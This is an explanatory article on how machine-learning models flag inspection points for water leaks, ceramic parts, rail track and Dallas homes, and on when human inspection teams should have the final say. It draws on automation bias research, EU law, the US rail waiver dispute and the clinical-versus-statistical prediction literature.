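# Who decides where to inspect: AI-flagged inspection points and the final say of inspection teams

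## What the model does and what the inspection team does

Inspection is the search for defects and violations, such as a leak under a street, a hairline crack in a machine part or a false entry in a tax return. Few organisations can examine everything they are responsible for, so someone has to choose where to look. Water utilities, restaurant inspectorates, tax authorities, factories, railways, nuclear plants and security checkpoints now make some or all of that choice with the help of a statistical or machine-learning model. The model processes data on many places, parts, premises or cases, called inspection points, and flags those that merit inspection or seem to show a defect. People then act on the flags and usually make the final decision.

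Water pipes show why utilities want help choosing where to inspect. The Honolulu Board of Water Supply needed six years to inspect its 2,100-mile system by hand, according to ASTERRA's *Satellite-Based Infrastructure Intelligence For Advanced Leak Detection Technology*, a case study from a company that sells satellite leak detection. On that schedule, a hidden leak that opened the day after a crew passed could run for most of six years.

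An inspection team can have the final say over two different decisions. The selection decision is which points people will inspect. The finding decision, made after somebody has looked, is whether a defect or violation is present and what should follow. A team that holds only one of them can still truthfully claim that a human has the final say. For example, a tax auditor who must open the cases at the top of a computer's list, but may close any of them as she sees fit, makes the finding decision and has no say in selection. A factory supervisor who picks the batches for testing, on a machine that passes or rejects them without appeal, makes only the selection decision.

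### Choosing where to look: satellites and water leaks

In satellite leak detection, the model selects places to inspect. A radar satellite passes over a city, and software searches the returning signal for wet soil at the depth of the pipes. Water escaping from a main changes how the surrounding soil responds to radar, and treated drinking water has its own signature. In the Portland Water Bureau's description of its program in Oregon, ASTERRA's scan results are then compared with a map of the city's pipes, and staff receive a list of possible leaks to investigate. The industry calls the entries on such a list "points of interest". According to Portland Water Bureau's *World Water Loss Day* (2021), staff confirm each leak with acoustic equipment before any repair.

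After a pilot in 2021, Portland had its whole 2,250-mile system scanned by satellite in July 2023. According to Portland Water Bureau's *Out of this world! Using space to find water leaks in Portland*, the scan produced about 650 points of interest, covering roughly 8 percent of the network, and the bureau found about 300 leaks over seven months. Of the leaks the satellite picked up, 86 percent were invisible from the street.

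The hit rate is the share of inspected points at which the team finds a defect. It can't be calculated from Portland's figures, because the bureau doesn't say how many points its crews visited and a single point can hold more than one leak. Dividing 300 by 650 gives 46 percent, but that is not a hit rate. The problem is clearer in a more recent British programme. In 2025 ASTERRA sent Affinity Water 763 likely locations; crews investigated 546 of them and found 902 leaks, according to *Satellite Leak Detection finds 902 leaks across 9,000km*, a case study by SUEZ, one of the suppliers. That is 1.65 leaks per point investigated, whereas a hit rate can't exceed 1. An older California trial of the Utilis satellite system reported more detail. WWD's *Detecting Leaks With Satellite Imagery* gives 79 leaks, or 0.69 per site investigated, but also records that 29 percent of the sites were "quiet"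 and that at 17 more the crew heard something it could not trace. The hit rate was therefore at most 71 percent, and about 56 percent if those 17 sites had no leaks.

The water department in Arlington, Texas, has 1,470 miles of mains and a leak detection team of three, which used to rely largely on residents reporting water in the street. Burlison (2025), in *Arlington Water Utilities Uses Satellites to Detect Leaks, Save Water*, reports that ASTERRA's algorithm supplied approximately 340 potential locations, which led to 34 repaired leaks. The city also tried a rival firm, Paradigm, whose staff interpret the satellite data themselves and check it against the map of valves and hydrants. Seven of ten Paradigm points had leaks. Ten points are very few, and the usual 95 percent interval runs from about 35 to 93 percent. Even the low end is above ASTERRA's 10 percent, but that figure is right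 only if the crew checked all 340 locations, and Burlison does not give the number checked.

In these cities, the software drafts the list of inspection points, and the utility decides what to do with it. Affinity Water left 217 of its 763 locations unvisited, and the case study does not explain why. If crews looked at the flags and judged some of them poor, they were overriding the model. An override is a team's decision to drop a flagged point or to add one that the model did not flag. If crews ran out of time, the unvisited locations were not overrides. Either way, the set that counts is the final points, which are the ones people inspect after the team's choices are combined with the model's list. San Jose Water involves people earlier. Acoustic sensors on its network feed a machine-learning system, and human analysts review the results before any field investigation begins, according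 to Trenchless Technology's *San Jose Water Tauts Leak Detection Program*.

People always decide whether there is a problem at a flagged point. In Arlington, the crew puts listening devices on valves and over the pipe, triangulates the sound, and walks the ground with a microphone to pinpoint its source before digging. A false flag therefore wastes a trip but seldom leads to unnecessary digging.

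Crews cannot correct the model in this way where it flags nothing. Around 92 percent of Portland's network carried no flag after the 2023 scan, and Affinity's crews found their 902 leaks while inspecting less than 4 percent of the pipe the satellite covered. Residents still report water in the road, and utilities can still run ordinary acoustic surveys, but a hidden leak under unflagged ground may continue for a long time without anyone having decided to leave it. Such a leak is a miss, which means a defective point that the model does not flag, that nobody inspects, or that somebody inspects and wrongly clears. None of these utilities' figures includes a count of misses.

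### Judging what is there: ceramics at Sandia

At Sandia National Laboratories, a United States government laboratory that makes ceramic components for nuclear weapons, the model mainly helps with the finding decision. Inspectors there have traditionally spent up to an hour per part at a microscope, scanning every surface for cracks, chips and voids, which takes one to two years to learn. In *Sandia turns to lightweight AI to speed up ceramic inspections* (Buntz, 2026), project leader Jesse Adamczyk says manual visual inspection across industry is roughly 80 percent effective, because people tire and make mistakes.

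The new workflow starts with optical and acoustic images of the part. Software cuts each image into small patches, compares them with patterns it has learned from Sandia's defect data, and highlights the patches that look unusual. An operator, who always has the final say, sees the raw and highlighted images side by side in a web application and can confirm the flag, override it, or attach a label such as "crack". These labels become training data for later models. If neither the software nor the operator can tell what an anomaly is, staff pull the part from the line for manual examination or engineering review.

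The software sorts results by anomaly score, with the most likely defects at the top. An inspector using a microscope could spend 45 minutes on a part and find the defect only on the last side. With a ranked list, one glance may be enough to reject the part, since a single real defect justifies a rejection. But a pass is a claim about the whole part, including everything the software did not highlight.

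Sandia's operators have an advantage over a leak crew because the raw image is on the screen whether or not the model has marked anything, so an unflagged crack is at least visible to someone. Adamczyk relies on this in Sandia National Laboratories' *AI’s eyes to help with component inspections*, confident that "if there's a defect AI misses, the operator will catch it". This has not yet been measured. The laboratory scheduled the system to be running by early fall 2026 and aimed for it to mark more than 99 percent of defects. Some kinds of defect turn up in one part in a thousand or fewer, so the team has been hitting parts with a hammer to obtain examples. The model has the fewest examples of these defects to learn from, and an operator who trained for a week on the new system will not have seen many of them either.

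### The stages of automation

Portland and Sandia have both automated some functions and kept people in charge of others. The standard vocabulary for describing this division comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. They distinguished four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so it is more useful to ask how far each stage of an inspection is automated than whether the inspection as a whole is.

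Inspection goes through the four stages twice, first to decide where to go and then to decide what is there. The first pass ends with a visit to the point, which makes it possible to start the second.

| Stage | Portland: where to look | Portland: is there a leak? | Sandia: is there a defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Satellite radar | Staff with acoustic equipment | Optical and acoustic imaging |
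| Analysing it | Software, using a map of the pipes | Staff | Software scores anomalies; an operator compares them with the raw image |
| Choosing an action | Software proposes a list; staff work from it | Staff | Operator passes or rejects the part |
| Carrying it out | Crew travels to the point | Crew repairs the pipe | Staff pass the part on or pull it |

Staff are responsible for almost everything in the third column, but this doesn't help if a leak is dropped during the analysis in the second column, before they have a decision to make.

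The scheme describes who does what, but it is a weaker guide to how people will behave once the system is in place. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agreed with an earlier critic that schemes of this kind may not describe operators' behaviour in complex systems, and that the gap between the predictions and real life is frustrating. An operator may be assigned the third stage but in practice approve whatever comes out of the second.

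### A worked example

An invented example shows the consequences more easily than a real one, because the number of defects is known. Suppose an organisation is responsible for 10,000 points, of which 100 are defective. Its model flags 90 of the defective points, but also 5 percent of the 9,900 sound ones, or 495. The team therefore receives 585 flags, of which 90, or about 15 percent, are correct.

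This may sound like a bad model. It isn't. Had the team drawn 585 points by lot from the whole 10,000, it would have met about six defects instead of 90. The hit rate is low because defects are rare, and even a small error rate among 9,900 sound points produces a lot of false flags. If *p* is the share of points that are defective, *s* the share of defective points that the model flags and *f* the share of sound points that it flags, then

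hit rate = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

when the team inspects every flag and judges every point correctly. With *p* = 0.01, *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05 this gives 15.4 percent. Halve the number of defects, leave the model exactly as it was, and the hit rate falls to about 8 percent. Two cities that buy the same leak detection service can therefore report very different hit rates merely because one has leakier pipes.

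If the reviewers inspect all 585 flagged points and correctly clear the sound ones, but mistakenly clear a fifth of the defective ones (18 of 90), the organisation finds 72 of its 100 defects.

Of the 28 missed defects, 18 were at points that the model flagged and a person dismissed. Better reviewing would recover these. The other ten were among the 9,415 points that the model did not flag, so reviewing the flags more carefully would not find them. Because the reviewers have the final say only over flagged points, their decisions can bring the number of defects found anywhere from zero to 90, but no higher.

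The team can look for the ten defects the model missed only if it has the authority to add inspection points of its own. Even then, only about one in 940 unflagged points has a defect, compared with one in every six or seven flagged points, so a sensible manager with a limited number of crews will send them to the flagged points. The organisation's records will then show 585 inspections, 72 defects and a hit rate of 12 percent. They will list the other 513 points as clear, although 18 of them have defects, and will omit the ten defects the model missed. Lowering the model's flagging threshold or reserving some visits for points chosen at random would allow the team to inspect some of the points it now skips, but would also lead to more wasted trips.

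### Automation bias

A flag, or the lack of one, can influence reviewers, but the example treats their mistakes as independent of the model. Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than the evidence warrants. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on experiments with automated monitoring aids, Skitka names two kinds of mistake this bias can lead to. An omission error is a failure to notice or act on a problem because the system did not flag it. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, either without checking it against other available information or despite what that information shows.

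At Sandia, an operator would make an omission error by passing a part with a crack plainly visible in the raw image because the software had not highlighted it. Rejecting a sound part because the software had highlighted a patch of it would be a commission error. When the hypothetical reviewers dismissed 18 true flags, they made neither kind of error, because the model was right and they overruled it. People can miss defects by distrusting the model as well as by trusting it.

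The ten unflagged defects are harder to classify. If nobody visits them, they go unrepaired because the system did not flag them, even though no inspector has been inattentive. For a related reason, Alberdi et al. (2009) warn against terms like "over-reliance", which suggest a failing in the user and so invite more training or a stricter procedure. They point out that several mechanisms can produce an omission and that training does not address all of them. A leak crew that only receives a list of flagged streets will drive past the others, however alert it is.

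## The case for leaving the final decision to the inspection team

A leak crew allowed to add streets to its list can do better than the model if its members know something about those streets that the model's data leave out. Many kinds of inspectors make this claim, and accident investigators have sometimes backed them. After an Amtrak train derailed at Joplin, Montana, in September 2021, the National Transportation Safety Board wrote that automated track inspection misses a range of unusual hazards that people can detect, and should not replace an inspector physically examining the track. Senators opposed to cutting inspections quoted the board in a letter released by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2025).

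A single fact can change which restaurant an inspector should visit. Suppose a model gives one restaurant a 5 percent chance of a serious violation and another a 20 percent chance, but the inspector knows that the first restaurant's head cook has just left. If such departures are six times as common at restaurants with serious violations as at those without, and the model's data do not already reflect this one, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by six. Odds of 5 to 95 become 30 to 95, a 24 percent chance, and the inspector is right to visit the first restaurant instead. But if departures are equally common at both kinds of restaurant, the first restaurant's chance is still 5 percent, and she should visit the second. Inspectors therefore need to know relevant facts and judge how strongly those facts predict violations, and only field trials can test whether they do.

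Inspectors may also be the first to notice that a model has become unreliable. A model learns from past cases, and its scores can become inaccurate when a utility replaces its pipes or a factory changes supplier. Suppose half of a model's flags normally lead to a leak. If nothing has changed and the points are independent, a crew has less than one chance in 1,000 of visiting ten flagged points and finding no leaks. After ten such visits, the crew has good reason to stop trusting the list. If it also has the authority to depart from the list, it can go back to its own methods that week, before anyone retrains the model. The crew gets no such warning when the model fails to detect leaks in a new kind of pipe, because it isn't sent to those pipes.

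### Aims that the model leaves out

Most models rank inspection points by one quantity, such as the chance that an inspector will record a violation. An inspectorate usually wants to find violations, deter them, check that last year's repairs have held, and visit every district now and then. The severity of a violation also matters, so a main under a hospital with a 2 percent chance of bursting may deserve a visit before one under a field with a 20 percent chance.

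Dallas is a good example of a city with a goal other than catching offenders. In 2026 it began photographing homes from its garbage trucks to look for violations of its property code. In Data-Smart City Solutions' *New Tools to Improve the Quality of City Spaces*, the city's chief data officer, Brita Andercheck, says that roughly 80 percent of owners comply voluntarily after a letter from the city. The article concludes that cities should count repaired porches, not tickets. A model trained on past citations would learn to find the owners who ignore letters, but a city that wants repairs might do better to write first to the owners who would comply.

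A modeller can reply that the formula should include these aims, for example by multiplying each probability by the harm a defect would do and adding a bonus for districts that nobody has visited lately. This often works, and it weakens the argument for overrides. But people still have to choose the weights, and a team may discover that a weight is wrong only when the formula ranks an absurd case first. Having several aims is a strong reason for people to control what the model optimises, but a weaker one for letting them depart from the ranking point by point.

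### Someone to answer and someone to appeal to

When an inspection misses a defect and a machine injures somebody, the victim, the court and the insurer want an explanation from a person or organisation that can bear the consequences. A model cannot pay damages or lose a licence. In the United States, the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, and according to a legal commentary in the National Law Review, they cannot hand this duty to a vendor or an algorithm. The federal safety agency, OSHA, has issued no rules specific to AI in safety programmes, but its existing rules require people to carry out some inspections, such as the periodic checks of procedures for cutting power to a machine during maintenance.

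An employer has the same duty whether a person or a model chose the inspection points, so the law does not require a factory to give its inspectors the final say over every flag. It does give the factory a strong reason to, because an employer who is liable for missed hazards wants someone on the floor who can act on a hazard. The same commentary advises employers to let people make the final call on stopping or restarting work. Holding inspectors answerable is fair only if they could have decided otherwise, and critics object that an inspector's signature may simply shift blame onto someone who had no such power.

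People under inspection also have an interest in a human making the final decision. A homeowner cited for tall grass may have a permit for a wildflower meadow, and the model may not account for permits. She needs an official who can look at the permit and drop the case right away, without waiting for a software update. This supports human authority over findings far more than over the selection of inspection sites, since few legal systems let anyone appeal against merely being inspected. It doesn't apply to water mains or ceramic parts, because no one is there to be treated unfairly.

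### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns several of these reasons into legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, a provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly, and stop it. They must also be able to choose not to use it in a particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

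Article 14 names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, particularly when the system supplies recommendations for a human decision. A list of flagged inspection points is such a recommendation. But a provider does not have to show that overseers resist the bias or catch a given share of the model's errors. The article also does not require a person to approve each output, except in remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

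Few of the inspection systems described so far would clearly count as high-risk if a European organisation used them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and its preamble gives water pressure monitoring as an example. A model that protects a network from dangerous bursts probably qualifies, but a satellite survey that a utility buys to lose less water is less likely to. The list does not include restaurant hygiene, and the preamble says that systems intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities do not count as law enforcement. A supplier can also argue that a listed system is exempt because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment and poses no significant risk, but the exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals.

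A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment under EU product law, such as a lift. A camera that rejects scratched tiles is not a safety component. For railway and aviation-security equipment, the Act leaves the detailed requirements to sector legislation, so Article 14 does not apply directly.

None of these duties applies yet. The rules for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for safety components of products on 2 August 2028.

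### When the score is already the decision

European data protection law already restricts some automated inspection decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

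Europe's data protection authorities stated in 2018 guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that uses personal data to score how likely people are to meet future payments. A lender turned down an applicant after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it was calculated. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and argued that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to the refusal of a consumer loan. If the Court had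 treated the score as mere preparation, SCHUFA would not have owed applicants an explanation of a decision, and the lender could not have explained the score.

By the same reasoning, a tax office whose auditors open nearly every case at the top of a computer's list may have let the computer decide, even though an auditor signs each file. The Court has not extended its reasoning to such cases, and its judgment concerned a private agency and a loan contract. It is also unsettled whether being chosen for an audit, rather than billed after one, affects a person significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The regulation protects only living individuals, so a limited company that runs a restaurant could not rely on it.

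### Certified inspectors and qualified systems

In non-destructive testing, which uses methods such as ultrasound and X-rays to find flaws without damaging the part, the authority to judge results depends on proven skill. The international standard ISO 9712 divides inspectors into three levels. Level 1 inspectors carry out tests under supervision and may not take responsibility for assessing the results. Level 2 inspectors may interpret and evaluate the results, and Level 3 inspectors can take charge of a whole testing operation. Candidates need training, experience and adequate eyesight, and they must pass an examination.

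Europe's nuclear industry also tests the inspection system as a whole, including equipment, procedure and staff. The method comes from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), which plant operators set up. It combines a technical justification, a written case that the system will find the defects it is meant to find, with practical trials on test pieces that contain known flaws. In some trials the inspectors do not know where the flaws are. In 2021 ENIQ issued Recommended Practice 13, which extends this approach to systems that use machine learning.

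The written case is harder to make for a learned model. An engineer can use physics to explain why a crack of a certain depth should return a detectable echo. With a neural network, the case depends much more on which flaws were in the training data and whether the test flaws were new to the model. Retraining also produces a different model from the one that passed the trials. Sandia's practice of training later models on its operators' labels may improve detection, but under a strict qualification scheme each new version would need fresh evidence.

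Certification and qualification support leaving the final decision with people only while there is better evidence for people's reliability than for the model's. If a frozen model passed blind trials on a certain kind of flaw more reliably than Level 2 inspectors did, the same reasoning would support giving the model more authority over that kind of flaw.

### The American dispute over track inspection

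American railroads have already asked their regulator to let automated inspection replace some human inspection. Federal rules generally require people to inspect busy main-line track by eye twice a week. Railroads also run automated systems, which The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology* describes as arrays of cameras and lasers on a locomotive or railcar. These systems measure track geometry, such as the distance between the rails and their alignment.

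The regulator began approving tests of these systems in 2018, some with fewer visual inspections. An advisory working group met 11 times to consider the results, but its task closed in March 2024 without agreement, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's decision letter (2025). In October 2024 the agency proposed a rule, *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (Federal Railroad Administration, 2024), in which it praised the technology for detecting small changes in geometry quickly and accurately but said it was no substitute for visual inspection. Six months later the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade body, asked for a waiver that would cut visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month.

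The railroads argue that automated systems find defects earlier, that fewer patrols mean fewer injuries to inspectors, and that inspectors could spend the saved time in riskier places. In FreightWaves' *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests*, an AAR spokesman says automated inspection has in some cases reduced geometry defects by 90 percent. According to the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a group that welcomed the waiver, a federal appeals court had also ruled for the railroad BNSF, finding the agency's reasons for an earlier refusal "arbitrary and capricious".

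Norfolk Southern ran an 18-month test with fewer visual checks and reported improvements even in areas that the automated system could not detect, according to Railway Supply. If so, the inspectors may have used their freed time well. But a railroad that looks less often for loose fasteners will also record fewer of them, so a fall in recorded defects would not by itself prove an improvement.

The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions, supports adding automated inspection to the existing visual inspections but objects to replacing them. It says that the technology finds some geometry defects better than the human eye. BMWED, the track workers' union, says that 74 percent of the defects human inspectors identify are of kinds that automated systems are not designed to detect, including bad ties, failed fasteners and washouts. SMART-TD (2025), which represents train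 crews, quotes testimony that the systems can detect only about 27 percent of the 27 types of defect that inspectors train to find.

The 90 percent and 74 percent figures can both be right. The AAR's figure covers only geometry defects, which are what the machines measure. BMWED's covers only defects that people found, so it leaves out those that people missed and a machine caught. It therefore does not support the stronger claim in a union publication, quoted in Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026), that automated systems can detect only 26 percent of all track defects. SMART-TD's figure counts types of defects, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. Settling the matter would require knowing how many derailments the second weekly inspection prevents, and none of these percentages measures that.

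On 5 December 2025 the agency granted part of the request for five years and opened the waiver to all railroads.

| | The AAR's request | The agency's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection, normally twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Automated geometry inspection | Once a month | At least once a month |
| Deadline for acting on the most serious geometry defects | 48 hours | At once |
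| Deadline for other geometry defects | 72 hours | 24 hours |

The most serious defects are those that would force the railroad to lower the track's speed class by two or more steps.

Under the waiver, people still decide which flags are defects. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, a qualified employee must review the data, but everything the system reports counts as a defect unless that employee judges it to be an error. Staff must then verify each defect on the track. The deadlines run from the moment the employee validates the data, so the agency requires prompt review because a slow reviewer could delay a repair.

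If automated inspection finds more than 2.0 geometry defects per 100 miles tested, or more than 0.1 of the most serious kind, the railroad loses the reduced schedule and must return to the normal number of visual inspections until the rate falls. This rule protects against deterioration that the machines can measure. It would not be triggered by a rise in broken fasteners, which are among the defects that the unions fear the railroads will miss. The agency can also pause the waiver after derailments or if its own inspectors' reports differ significantly from the railroad's.

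The agency will consider further cuts after the first year. CSX planned to use the waiver on more than 3,000 route miles from July 2026. BMWED (2026) said in June that the railroads' first reports did not show earlier detection of defects, though one month is a short trial and the union is a party to the dispute. The *Secure Tracks Act*, a bill published by the Office of Senator Baldwin, would write twice-weekly visual inspection of faster main-line track into law.

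Derailments near Altoona, Pennsylvania, show how hard the waiver will be to judge. Four trains derailed there in 2026, two of them after the waiver took effect locally on 2 August. But Norfolk Southern told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region, so nobody can blame those two accidents on fewer inspections. A year without derailments would have been equally uninformative because, as the agency warns in its letter, data from a railroad that inspects as often as before cannot show that inspecting less is safe.

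### Dallas and its courtesy notices

In Dallas the flagged points are people's homes. *Dallas AI blight score* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the city has put two cameras on each of 50 trucks that collect brush and bulky waste, aiming to scan every street about once a month. Software from City Detect searches the pictures for debris, graffiti, structural damage and other possible violations, and gives each a "blight score" from 1 to 4. City employees review the detections and decide whether to send the owner a courtesy notice, which asks for a repair and carries no fine. FOX 4's *AI-powered cameras on Dallas trash trucks result in almost 4,000 notices*, citing a city memo, reports that a code officer must inspect the property in person before the city issues a citation.

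NBC 5, a local television station, obtained the city's records and reported the first figures. By 1 September 2026 the cameras had flagged more than 21,000 properties, and the city had sent about 1,800 notices after staff review, or roughly one for every 12 flagged properties. A supporter of the programme could take this to mean that careful reviewers rejected more than nine in ten of the software's flags.

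The two numbers can't show this, because they don't include how many flags anyone had reviewed. Many of the 19,000 flags that hadn't led to notices may have been waiting for review. In KERA News' *New investigation finds Dallas AI code enforcement cameras may target low-income neighborhoods* (2026), an interview from later in September, NBC 5's reporter still put the detections at 21,000, but the notices had risen to 3,700. The share of detections that led to notices had doubled to nearly 18 percent in less than three weeks, and the reviewers' standards are unlikely to have changed that much in that time.

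Reviewers may also have dismissed real violations as trivial. The units are uncertain too. The KERA interview gives 21,000 possible violations, Popular AI reports 21,000 properties, and the city memo, according to FOX 4, gives 10,000 properties scanned. One notice might cover several violations at the same house.

A notice also does not prove that there was a violation. It shows that an employee agreed with the software about a photograph, and both may have been wrong. The 80 percent compliance rate that Andercheck gives for city letters is weak evidence of violations, since an owner who receives a mistaken letter may trim the hedge anyway. Citations are better evidence because an officer has visited. By mid-September there were 57 citations at 34 properties, but these were not a random sample of the homes that had received notices. According to KERA News, 68 percent of the citations were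 in three predominantly Black and Hispanic council districts in South Dallas. Nobody can tell whether the programme treats those districts unfairly without knowing where the violations are.

An owner who thinks the city is wrong can question a courtesy notice or have a formal hearing over a citation. Popular AI found it much less clear whether she is entitled to see the image and the score, or to contest the software's classification before enforcement goes further. If she can't see the image, she may have trouble explaining to the reviewer what is wrong with it.

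Dallas could measure its reviewers' accuracy by sending code officers to a random sample of homes that received notices and another of homes whose flags the reviewers dismissed, without telling the officers which homes were in which group. A third sample, of homes the cameras never flagged, would give the first estimate of how many violations the cameras miss.

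## The case for following the model's ranking

Letting inspectors change a model's list helps only if their changes improve it on average. Supporters of following the ranking doubt that they do. They argue that once a model predicts violations better than inspectors do, most changes replace a better guess with a worse one, and the few good changes do not make up for the rest.

The argument is older than machine learning. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of using facts about a person to predict outcomes, such as whether a parolee would reoffend. An expert can weigh the facts and make a judgement, or a formula can combine them the same way every time. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the expert.

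In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues compared 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and experts did in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two performed about equally well. When accuracy is similar, the formula is still the better choice for routine work because it costs little to run and gives the same answer each time it is given the same data. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, treat case conferences, in which experts discuss a case together, as part of the informal approach that formulas usually match or beat.

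These studies dealt with human health and behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about pipes and kitchens. They also don't show whether a particular utility's model predicts better than its crews. The argument for following the ranking depends on the model predicting better, so somebody has to check that locally.

### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which anyone should overrule a formula. Suppose it gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but this one is easy to verify and makes it almost certain that he won't go.

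Inspectors do come across such facts. A restaurant that closed for good last week needs no hygiene inspection, whatever its score. But most of what inspectors know is weaker evidence. In the earlier example, the head cook's departure raised a restaurant's chance of a serious violation from 5 to 24 percent. That justified the visit, but the inspector would still probably find nothing serious. If she treats every such clue as decisive, she will make many bad swaps.

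How often does she have to be right? Suppose she drops a flagged restaurant with a 40 percent chance of a serious violation and visits one of her own choosing. If she really knows something decisive about it, its chance is 80 percent. If she only thinks she does, it is an ordinary unflagged restaurant with a 10 percent chance. She gains 40 percentage points when she is right and loses 30 when she is wrong, so she breaks even if she is right three times in seven, or 43 percent of the time. If *m* is the flagged restaurant's chance, *b* the chance at a restaurant about which she knows something decisive, and *o* the chance at an ordinary one, then

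break-even share = (*m* − *o*) / (*b* − *o*)

If a better model raises *m* to 60 percent, the inspector has to be right five times in seven. Her changes can therefore make a strong model's list worse even if the same knowledge would let her improve a weak model's list.

People claim the exception too often, partly because almost every restaurant has something unusual about it. An inspector who drops a flagged restaurant also seldom learns what she would have found there, but she remembers the hunch that led her to a filthy kitchen. Grove and colleagues found that experts did relatively worse when the data included an interview, even though one would expect an expert to learn facts that justify an exception in an interview.

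### How consistent inspectors are

A model's score for a restaurant does not depend on an inspector's schedule or previous stop, but the violations she records there do. In *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) analysed thousands of food safety inspections and found that each successive inspection in an inspector's day produced 3.15 percent fewer citations. At that rate, the fourth restaurant of the day receives about 9 percent fewer citations than it would have received as the first. Inspections that risked running past the inspector's usual finishing time produced 5.07 percent fewer. Each extra violation at the previous stop raised citations at the next restaurant by 1.51 percent. Ibanez and Toffel also checked whether inspectors were leaving cleaner places for later in the day, and found that this did not explain the decline.

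These effects are small for any one restaurant. An average inspection finds 2.4 violations (Food Safety News, *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations*, 2018), so moving a restaurant one place later in the day reduces the count by less than a tenth of a violation. In the final version of their paper, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would detect 11 percent more violations if schedules removed the daily effects and doubled the effects of the previous stop. An inspector's familiarity with a restaurant seems to matter more. The economists Jin and Lee found that a new restaurant inspector reports 13 to 18 percent more violations than the previous inspector did on a second visit, even after allowing for differences in strictness. They attribute the gap to the new inspector's closer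 attention.

Inspectors of manufactured parts also miss many defects. In an experiment that Sandia ran for the US nuclear weapons programme, 82 inspectors examined 140 precision parts for eight kinds of defect. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* reports that they rejected 85 percent of the defective parts but also 35 percent of the good ones. At those rates, inspectors checking a batch of 1,000 parts, ten of them defective, would catch eight or nine of the defective parts and reject nearly 350 good ones.

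*Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) summarizes See's earlier review of inspection research going back to the 1950s. In that research, error rates of 20 to 30 percent were common, and misses were more frequent than false alarms. No defect is detected by every inspector, and detection also varies over time. See hoped that a second inspector could recheck the parts the first was unsure about, but in the experiment this was neither effective nor efficient.

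Choosing better inspectors is difficult too. Sandia researchers tested more than 1,000 airport baggage screeners and found large differences between individuals. But no test or group of tests explained more than 4 percent of the variation in accuracy in any sample of reasonable size, according to See, Drury and colleagues, in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*.

Error rates can be much higher in hard conditions. Leach and Morris (1998), in *Cognitive factors in the close visual and magnetic particle inspection of welds underwater*, measured error rates of 47 percent for close visual inspection and 24 percent for magnetic particle inspection. Examiners also missed flaws at the Shearon Harris and Palisades plants that later reviewers could see clearly in the recorded data, according to a report published by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC.

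Nearly all of this evidence is about the finding decision, so it is weaker evidence about selection. An inspector who misses violations late in the afternoon may still know which restaurants are dirty. A consistent formula also doesn't always beat inconsistent people. If it underrates one kind of kitchen, it underrates every kitchen of that kind, whereas different inspectors' mistakes partly cancel out.

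### What OSHA could have gained

The best estimate of what better selection could achieve comes from workplace safety. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1 percent of the workplaces they oversee. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran a programme that sent inspectors to workplaces with high reported injury rates. The data were old by the time inspectors used them. The 2008 list, for example, relied on injuries from 2006.

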